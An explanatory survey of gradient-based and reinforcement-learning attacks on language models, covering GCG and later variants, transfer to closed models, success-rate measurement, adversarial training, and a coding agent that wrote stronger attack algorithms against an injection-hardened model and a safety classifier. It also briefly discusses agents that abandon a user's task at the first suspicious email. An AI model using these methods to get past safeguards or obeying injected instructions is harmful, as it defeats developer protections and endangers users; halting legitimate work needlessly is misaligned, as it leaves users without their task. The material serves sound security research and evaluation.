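# Gradient-based, reinforcement-learning and semantically constrained attacks on language models, and the defences they have shaped

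## What an adversarial attack on a language model is, and how it is measured

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input, found by search, that makes the model do something its developer or user does not want. The input may look like gibberish, a polite paragraph, or an ordinary web page with an instruction hidden in it. The field grew out of work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Around 2013, researchers found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make such a program name the wrong object. Researchers first learned much of what they now know about testing language models from this work on images.

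A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. The draw is usually random, so the same question can get different replies.

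A model trained only to continue text from the internet will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, so that it refuses certain requests. After this safety training, a request for help with a crime is very likely to get a refusal, and an answer is very unlikely but not necessarily impossible. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, a hundred times each. A second language model graded the replies, and for half of the requests it counted at least one of the hundred as a harmful answer. Llama 2 is old and nobody had checked the grader's accuracy, but the experiment shows the kind of improbable reply that attackers try to make probable by finding the right input.

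### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce something that its developer has trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, who hides instructions in data that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, so that the model will carry them out. The usual targets are agents, meaning models that can call tools, for example to send mail or run code. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to an old problem in computer security. The developer's trusted instructions and the untrusted data reach the model as one input, without a clear separation between them.

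The correct response also differs. A model can simply refuse a jailbreak, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that an agent that stops work at the first suspicious email may have prevented a theft but has also left the user's task unfinished. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the week's mail, and one message contains an order to forward all the others to a stranger. The agent should ignore the order and still use the text around it to write the summary. A model that refused everything would look perfectly secure if tests measured only whether attacks succeed, so careful tests of a defence also report its benign utility, which is how often the defended model completes legitimate tasks when nobody is attacking it.

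Writers use these terms differently. A taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST classified jailbreaking as "direct prompt injection". Willison called this a misclassification in a January 2024 blog post, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The third-party attack is also called "indirect prompt injection" and "agent hijacking".

### An attack as a constrained search

Jailbreaks and injections fit the same mathematical form. Write $x$ for the input, $S(x)$ for a score that rises as the attack comes closer to success, and $C$ for the set of inputs that the attacker may use. The attacker's problem is

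$$\max_{x \in C} S(x).$$

For images, both the score and the limits have precise definitions. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studies a version in which $C$ contains every picture where no pixel differs from the original by more than a small fixed amount. The score is the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right label. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, moves any pixel that is now outside the allowed range back into it, and repeats. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, takes a few lines of code and reliably fools undefended classifiers.

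In text, there is no token halfway between two words, so a gradient gives only a rough indication of which substitution might help. There is also no obvious $C$. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let the attacker of a language model write anything, and that "harmful" has no formula that a computer could maximise. Each study therefore has to choose its own score and limits. The score may be the probability that the reply opens with words of agreement, or a grade from another model. For an injection, it may be 1 if the agent carried out the planted instruction and 0 otherwise.

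The constraint $C$ might allow an attacker only to add an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens at the end of an unchanged request. A stricter $C$ might require low perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns the text's tokens about as much probability as those of natural prose. It might instead require semantic equivalence, meaning that a reworded input keeps the meaning of the original. Some attackers replace the constraint with a penalty and maximise $S(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ measures how badly $x$ violates the constraint and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

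Seen this way, the usual names for attacks describe different parts of the problem. "Gradient-based" describes how the attacker searches. So does "reinforcement learning", although there the attacker does not look for a single $x$. The attacker trains a language model $\pi$, the attacker policy, to write attacks with a high average score:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\,[S(x)].$$

Training such a policy takes a lot of computation, but the trained policy can then write attacks for new tasks with little. "Semantically constrained" describes $C$ and does not specify the search method, so an attacker can use gradients to look for fluent text, or reward a policy only for rewordings that keep the meaning.

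Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reduce most of these methods to a loop of four steps: propose candidate inputs, score them against the target, select the promising ones, and update whatever generates the next candidates. A gradient attack uses the gradient to propose token swaps, runs the model on each, keeps the best and computes a new gradient from there. In reinforcement learning, the policy proposes a batch of attacks, and the update changes its weights so that it writes more attacks like those that scored well. A genetic search keeps a population of prompts and uses a language model to mutate the ones selected. People follow the same loop when they try a prompt, read the refusal and revise the prompt. Nasr and colleagues still judged expert humans better at this than the algorithms, whereas algorithms had been better than humans at attacking image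 models.

How well the scoring step works depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, so they can inspect its internal states and compute gradients. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, but normally only the developer has it to a closed one. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can see when a change to the input raises the chance of a forbidden reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, even though the model still refuses nearly every time. If the outputs are only text, the attacker can hardly detect the same improvement, because the model refuses both inputs. The attacker then needs another signal, typically from a second model that grades how close each reply came to the forbidden one. The attacker can also use transfer, which means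 finding an attack on an open model and trying it on the closed one.

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a great deal of computing power at every level of access, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They treat the resources needed to break it as a separate question. They argue that a defence is not secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

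### Static and adaptive tests

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it. This static test measures resistance only to those attacks. An adaptive attack changes with its target, but people often confuse two senses of "adaptive". He and colleagues call an attack defence-adaptive if its designer knew how the defence worked and built the attack around it, and iterative-adaptive if it revises its inputs based on how the target responds. An automated search can be iterative-adaptive even if its designer knew nothing about the defence.

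Image researchers came to insist on adaptive tests after proposed defences repeatedly failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an early case, in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined nine defences from papers recently accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that all nine could withstand white-box attackers, but seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients.

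In a typical case, the defence first cleans the image with a step that has no usable derivative. The gradient search then fails and the defence looks strong, even though the images that would fool the classifier still exist. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as normal but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Since a cleaned image closely resembles the original, the resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. With this and two other techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part, within the limits that each defence's designers had set. They also listed signs of this problem. For instance, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, something is wrong with the white-box attack, because a white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has and more.

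*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, warned that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because those settings had been tuned against older defences. Researchers largely took this advice, and by 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to circumvent all thirteen defences they examined. Often the defence's designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that each defence needs an attack worked out by hand.

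The same thing happened in language-model research. Nasr and colleagues found that most new defences were tested against either old lists of prompts or off-the-shelf searches with small budgets. When they attacked twelve of these defences adaptively, they broke most of them. CAISI's work on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024 shows how much the choice of test can matter for a single model. The strongest existing injection attack hijacked the agent in 11% of single attempts. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, using one set of user tasks, and tried them on held-out tasks. The best of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time.

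### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

One image defence did survive the retest of 2018. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for a change to the image, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes the attacker may make, and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that most increases the loss for a given image and weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two by attacking a batch of images with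 projected gradient descent, updating the weights so that the model labels the attacked images correctly, and then attacking the updated model with the next batch.

The formula is attractive because if the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted attack on that image can work. But projected gradient descent only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points on several images and kept arriving at almost the same loss. This is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient methods would not find a much higher loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, their model still labelled 46% correctly under the strongest attack they tried, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47%. Three of the defences that obfuscated gradients fell to 0% on the same kind of test or a harder one.

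Adversarial training protects a model poorly if the attack in its inner step is weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combining adversarial training with another idea were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training failed to find the damaging examples. Even when done well, adversarial training has drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists the main ones: it scales poorly to large models, it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others.

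For a language model, the trainer replaces $x+\delta$ with an attacking text and uses a loss that is high when the model complies. The inner problem becomes a search over all the text an attacker might write, and nobody can solve it or tell how far a given answer falls short of the optimum. Developers train on the attacks they find, so the model gets no training against any attack their search misses.

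### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate can be at least two different fractions. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks, the per-attempt rate is the share of the 5,000 attempts that succeed, and the per-task rate is the share of the 50 tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that the name suggests a per-attempt rate, but published rates are usually per-task, and studies differ in how many attempts they make at each task.

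The arithmetic explains why this matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, then all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so that

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $K = 100$, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. Both 1% and 63% are accurate success rates for the same attack, the first per attempt and the second over 100 attempts.

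Published comparisons have allowed some attacks more tries than others. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a method that only varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% with 392 replies per request, while a gradient attack scored 31% with one. In their own experiment, they sent Llama 2 7B plain harmful requests, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies very random, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries, but the judges differed, so the comparison is rough.

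The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that $p$ is constant, which is usually false. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts succeed more often than the formula predicts. A model set to always give its most probable reply will answer a repeated prompt the same way, so repetition gains nothing. Success rates also differ between tasks. If attacks succeed 2% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts per task they will have succeeded on only about 43% of tasks, and further attempts cannot raise this above 50%.

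In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. On any one prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts $k$, as the formula predicts. Averaged over prompts, it shrank much more slowly for most models, roughly as $k^{-b}$ for some constant $b$, because a minority of prompts had tiny success rates. Figures from the security firm Gray Swan for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, show the same flattening. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injection attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. So a single-attempt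 rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker, and the formula can overstate it when applied to an average rate. Risk is therefore best measured at the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

All of this assumes that the tester can recognise a successful attack. This is often easy for injections, where the tester can check, for example, whether the agent sent an email. For jailbreaks, the tester has to judge the reply, and nearly always uses a program to do it. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three models. The attack's per-task success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded the replies for substance. On one of the models, most of the selected replies only translated the request back into English.

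A judge whose error rates vary between models can make equally vulnerable models appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured success rate as $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. False positives are a bigger problem when an attack is tried many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one "success" among a hundred harmless replies.

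## Greedy Coordinate Gradient and the gradient attacks that followed it

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust one slightly along a gradient as they can a pixel. The model converts each token into a row of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient with respect to those numbers is easy to compute. But a small step along that gradient almost always ends at a point that matches no token's embedding, so an attacker who can only send text cannot follow the gradient directly.

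Trying every single-token swap instead would mean running the model about 640,000 times to make one change, given 20 adjustable tokens and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a shortcut for classifiers that read text one character at a time. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that character's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. The classifier's loss $J$ has a derivative with respect to every number in the list, including the zeros. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the loss should change by about

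$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give this estimate for every possible swap at every position. The estimate can be wrong because the slope may change between the current character and the new one. Even so, a search that combined several swaps made a news classifier mislabel more than 90% of articles with high confidence. Swapping whole words was harder because a new word tends to change the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only similar words of the same part of speech, they found 41 adversarial sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

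HotFlip alters one particular text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) uses gradients to find token sequences that work when attached to any input, and tests them on text classification, reading comprehension and text generation. AutoPrompt (2020) used the same kind of gradient estimate to write prompts automatically. People could jailbreak safety-trained chat models by hand, but as late as 2023 some researchers reported that they could not get automatic searches to work reliably on them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG.

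### How GCG works

GCG leaves the harmful request $q$ unchanged and searches for an adversarial suffix $s$. The attacker picks a target opening $y^*$, in which the model agrees to help and restates the task, and minimises the negative log-probability of that opening:

$$L(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid q \oplus s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(y^*_i \mid q \oplus s,\; y^*_{<i}).$$

Here $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text and $T$ is the number of tokens in the opening. A loss of 0 would mean the model is certain to begin this way, and a loss of 2.0 means it does so with about 14% probability.

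Zou and colleagues hoped that a model that began its response by agreeing would go on to fulfil the request. They considered targeting a complete harmful answer, but that would force one exact wording when the model might more naturally produce many others. Targeting only the first word would constrain the output too little, because a suffix could tell the model to forget the request and do something harmless, and the model would agree to that instead. Restating the task in the opening ties the agreement to the original request.

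At each step of the search, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors of the current suffix's tokens, which predicts the effect of every possible swap, as in HotFlip. For each position, they shortlist the 256 replacements with the lowest predicted loss, which makes 5,120 swaps for a 20-token suffix. They draw 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting suffix to compute its true loss. The suffix with the lowest true loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

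Suppose the current loss is 2.0, and the gradient predicts that swap A will lower it by 1.1 and swap B by 0.7. When the attacker runs the model, A gives a loss of 1.9 and B gives 1.4. The prediction for B was nearly right, but the prediction for A was far off because the slope changed between the old token and the new one. GCG keeps B, which raises the probability of the target opening from about 14% to about 25%. An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would have chosen A and lowered the loss by only 0.1.

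Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps for a 20-token suffix, which took 256,000 exact evaluations and 500 gradient computations. That is a lot of computation for one suffix, but trying every swap once would take more than twice as many evaluations.

GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt, but AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests a mixture of swaps from all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates per step and used them to try to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

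The attacker can also look for one suffix that works on many requests. They choose each swap by the total loss across those requests, and across several models if these share a vocabulary. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the current ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a universal GCG suffix trained on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests, against 35% for AutoPrompt. Surprisingly, GCG succeeded on only 56% of requests when it searched for a separate suffix for each one.

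### The first transfer results

Zou and colleagues then tried 388 harmful requests on closed models, using suffixes they had found on two related open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The percentages below are shares of requests.

| Target model | Request alone | Best single 20-token suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
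| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column gives the attacker four tries: three short suffixes and a longer one that combines them. PaLM 2 also got eight chances to reply to each prompt, because its replies were random. The highest success rates are therefore partly due to repeated attempts. The single-suffix results were still startling in 2023, because nobody had used the gradients of these closed models and, in most cases, the plain request had failed nearly every time.

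Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that longer searches could make transfer worse. In one run, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the search, then fell as the suffix became too specialised to the open models, where the loss was still slowly improving.

Some early results also relied on a crude scoring rule, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) attributes to Zou and colleagues. The rule counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about thirty phrases, such as apologies or the word "illegal". Nguyen and colleagues have since shown how much such a rule can inflate a success rate. It can also understate the rate, since a fully harmful reply that contains the word "illegal" would count as a refusal.

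### Why GCG is unreliable

In later studies, GCG's success rate has varied widely between models. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested it on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. GCG succeeded on 94% of them against Mistral-7B, 45% against Qwen2.5-7B and 11% against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) used shorter searches of 150 steps on requests from two benchmarks. Against Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 44% of requests from one benchmark and 54% from the other. Against Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 28% from each.

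Results for a single model vary too. When GCG optimised a separate suffix for each request, its success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 56% in Zou and colleagues, 54% in *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 40% in Eddoubi and colleagues, and 17% in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026). The requests and judges differed, and the size of the search almost certainly did too. Ciosek and colleagues spent roughly ten seconds on each suffix, while Xu and colleagues report 5.7 seconds for a single step of a GCG variant. Even allowing for different hardware, ten seconds is far short of a 500-step run. A defence reported to resist GCG may therefore have been tested against a very weak version of it.

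Even a long GCG search can fail if its objective is a poor measure of attack success. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a GCG suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google. This was close to ideal by GCG's measure, but after agreeing to help, the model completed the reply harmlessly. Geisler and colleagues call the objective inconsistent, a term from Tramèr and colleagues, because a better score does not always mean a stronger attack. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore return a suffix that fails. The problem may grow, since developers who train against GCG will naturally train against replies with this kind of opening.

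The search can also get stuck. GCG changes one token at a time and keeps only one suffix at each step, so it can reach a point where no single swap helps much, even though changing two or three tokens together would. It may also discard a slightly worse suffix that would have led to a better one. Such difficulties help explain why Nasr and colleagues found search over readable text more dependable than gradients.

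### Scoring the whole reply

Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening with a score for whatever the model actually replies. If $R(y)$ is the reward that a judge gives to reply $y$, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid q \oplus s)}\,[R(y)].$$

If the judge is well calibrated, so that $R(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is harmful, this average equals the model's overall probability of giving a harmful reply. An attacker cares about this quantity, which includes harmful replies in whatever wording each model uses.

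The difficulty is that the judge reads finished text, so there is no gradient from its score back to the suffix. Geisler and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. The attacker samples $K$ replies and estimates the gradient as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(R(y_i) - \bar{R}_{-i}\big)\, \nabla \log p(y_i \mid q \oplus s),$$

where $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other replies. If three replies score 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 1, −½ and −½. The search then makes the harmful reply more probable and the harmless ones less so. The rest of GCG stays as it was, with the same shortlists and exact re-scoring.

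Early in an attack, nearly every sampled reply is a refusal, which gives the search little to guide it. Geisler and colleagues therefore used up to four replies per step: a random sample, the reply the model gives when it always picks its most likely token, a ready-made agreeing reply or one from an earlier successful attack, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. The original GCG objective is the special case in which the only reply used is always the fixed opening, with a reward of 1.

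On harmful requests from the standard HarmBench set, the new objective roughly doubled GCG's success rate against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Against a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal activations, it raised success from 2% to 50%. Geisler and colleagues kept the attack's other settings constant, so the 2% came largely from a poor choice of objective and greatly overstated the strength of the defence. Each step of the new method takes more computation because the attacker has to generate and judge replies. Because the search maximises the judge's score, it will also find harmless replies that the judge rates too highly if those are easier to produce than harmful ones.

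Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack keeps the target opening but adds a penalty for what comes after it. First, they collect some of the model's own refusals. For a refusal $r$, the loss is

$$L_1(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid q \oplus s) + \alpha \log p(r \mid q \oplus s \oplus y^*).$$

The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises agreeing and then refusing. Once the model produces the opening, the attack switches to a loss of the same form, with the text the model has just written after the opening replacing $r$. The attacker does not know in advance what a harmful answer would look like, so the search keeps moving away from answers it has already seen. If the model refuses for several steps in a row, the attack returns to $L_1$.

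### A better choice of swaps

TAO-Attack also changes how GCG shortlists token swaps. GCG scores each swap by multiplying the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings by how well the move between them aligns with the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A long move can therefore rank high even if it is poorly aligned. With a gradient of length 1, a move of length 3 with an alignment of 0.4 scores 1.2, while a move of length 1 with an alignment of 0.9 scores only 0.9. But the gradient is a local estimate, so it is less reliable for longer moves. Xu and colleagues first keep the best-aligned swaps, then favour those with larger predicted reductions in loss.

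Xu and colleagues mainly compared TAO-Attack with I-GCG, a 2025 improvement on GCG that uses different target openings, can change several tokens at once and starts from a suffix that worked on an easier request. Both attacks had a 100% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 54% for plain GCG. To separate them, Xu and colleagues started both from the same fixed suffix and allowed up to 1,000 steps. TAO-Attack then succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2 after an average of 305 steps, compared with 68% and 604 steps for I-GCG. On Mistral-7B, TAO-Attack succeeded on 100% of requests after an average of 86 steps, and I-GCG on 80% after 406.

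Xu and colleagues also added their changes one at a time. GCG with I-GCG's style of target opening had a 55% success rate and took 702 steps. When swaps were chosen by direction first, the success rate rose to 65% and the steps fell to 620. Dropping I-GCG's opening and penalising refusals raised the success rate to 100% and cut the steps to 261, and the second loss saved only another 18 steps. Most of the gain therefore came from the objective, as Geisler and colleagues also found using a different method.

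The gradient seems to need surprisingly little precision. Ciosek and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict it from the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, which removes the need for a backward pass. This increased successful attacks per second by 532%, but the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8% on the model in question. Both results are for attacks that change embeddings directly, which no one can do by typing text.

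For GCG, predicted gradients brought a smaller but clearer improvement. The success rate was 19.4% on Llama 2 7B and 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 17.2% and 49.4% for exact gradients. These differences are within the margin of error, which makes sense because a bad prediction only wastes a place on GCG's shortlist, and exact re-scoring still decides which swap to keep. The number of successful attacks per second rose by a factor of 2 to 2.4 wherever the attack worked at all. However, the attacker has to retrain the predictor for every new model, so the method saves time only over many attacks. In one of the embedding experiments, it took between 1,280 and 2,113 attacks to make up for the training time.

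Ciosek and colleagues also tried random suffixes with no search, and these worked on 8.1% of HarmBench requests to Llama 2 7B. GCG reached only 17.2% in the same test, so it is useful to check how much of an attack's success comes from optimisation.

### Searching more widely

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, split the usual budget of 500 steps across several searches instead of running one long search. They ran ten searches of 30 steps each, continued the four most promising suffixes for another 50 steps each, and chose the final suffix from all fourteen results.

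Xiao and colleagues also changed how the search chooses among candidate suffixes. A search for a universal suffix normally minimises the average loss over its training requests. The loss for an easy request keeps falling long after the jailbreak works on it, so the average can improve without any progress on the hard requests. Their method counts how many requests have a loss below a threshold for each suffix, discards suffixes with low counts, and ranks the rest by a mixture of the average loss over all requests and the average over only the hardest ones.

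Xiao and colleagues trained each suffix on 20 HarmBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it on 200. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, and its average over seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. Using their new ranking only to choose the final suffix produced much of the gain on the other models, raising the average to 66.6%.

I-GCG, one of their baselines, reached 29.8% on Llama 2 in this experiment, well below plain GCG, although it had far outperformed GCG in Xu and colleagues' tests. The main difference is that Xu and colleagues searched for a new suffix for each request, while Xiao and colleagues needed one suffix for all requests. An attack that is best at one of these tasks may be mediocre at the other.

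Eddoubi and colleagues questioned whether adversarial tokens need to come at the end of the request, and ran GCG with the tokens in front of it. Prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%) but less often on Mistral-7B (71% against 94%). On the other three models, suffixes had success rates one to eight points higher. They then tried each string in both positions and counted a success if either worked, which raised the success rate for prefixes on Vicuna from 83% to 99%.

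A defence tested only against suffixes could miss attacks placed elsewhere in the prompt. But the attacker gets two tries in the two-placement figures and only one in the ordinary figures. It is hard to know how much of the gain comes from position without a comparison in which the second try is some other small change to the prompt.

### When suffixes transfer

The transfer results of 2023 have not held up well against newer closed models, at least in some tests. Xu and colleagues used each of three attacks to optimise one suffix on Vicuna, then tested the three suffixes on four closed models. TAO-Attack's suffix worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for GCG's. On GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash, no attack worked on more than 8% of requests, and GCG's success rates were 0%, 4% and 0% respectively.

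Using suffixes from Llama 2, Xiao and colleagues got a very different result. Plain GCG had a 44.8% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and their broader search had a 56.7% success rate. The two studies used different requests and judges, which may explain much of the gap. Xiao and colleagues' main comparison also has no figures for the requests without a suffix, so some of the apparent transfer could be replies the model would have given anyway. Their results on open models varied just as widely, from 93.2% on Mistral-7B to 7.2% on Gemma-7B with the same method.

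How well an attack string transfers often depends more on the target model than on the model used to find the string. In Eddoubi and colleagues' experiments with five open models, strings found on each of the other four models worked on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna, counting success in either placement. Strings found on the models other than Llama 2 worked on at most 1% of requests to Llama 2.

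GCG prompts do appear to transfer dependably from a published model to versions of it that have been trained further. Many companies build products on such versions, using their own data for the extra training. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) generated GCG prompts on several published models and tested them on five further-trained versions of each. The prompts worked best on versions of the model they were generated on. A simple classifier could also predict from the published model's internal activations which prompts would transfer, and the team built a stronger attack that uses such activations to guide the search. An attacker who can guess which public model a company started from may therefore be able to mount something close to a white-box attack, even if the company keeps its own weights secret.

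### Attack algorithms written by a coding agent

By 2026 GCG had more than thirty descendants, each with its own combination of tricks and settings. *Claudini* (2026), a study first released that March by researchers at MATS, Tübingen and Imperial College London, used a coding agent to improve them. The agent, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in most of the experiments, wrote the program that searches for jailbreaks rather than the jailbreaks themselves.

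The agent started with code for 33 published methods, their results, and a script that scored a new method within a fixed computing budget. It read the earlier results, wrote a new variant, ran it on a cluster, looked at the score and started again, mostly without human involvement. The researchers kept test targets that the agent could not see.

In the strictest comparison, the researchers used a task without meaning, in which the search had to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten random tokens. This task has no typical refusals or agreeable phrases to exploit, so it tests only the quality of the search. The agent ran 100 experiments, first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B and then on Gemma-7B. For comparison, the researchers took the 25 best published methods and tuned each one's settings with 100 trials of Optuna, a standard tuning program. On unseen targets for Qwen, the strongest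 published method had a loss of 4.02 with its original settings and 2.45 after tuning, while the agent's best method had a loss of 0.26. The agent's method also did best across a group of five models that included two the agent had never worked on, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

The researchers used these methods, unchanged, for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. The attacker had to make the model print a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best method succeeded on all 50 test instructions, and the best tuned baseline on 82% of them. On the 8B version, Opus's method reached 84% and a method by another agent, Kimi K2.6, reached 92%.

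In a separate experiment, the agent worked directly against its target, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. This open-weight model classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and an attacker must get past it to reach the model it protects. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Methods from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of these requests. The best published method succeeded on 47.5%, and TAO-Attack on 30%. That best published method is a GCG variant called I-GCG, but it is different from the I-GCG that Xu and colleagues tested.

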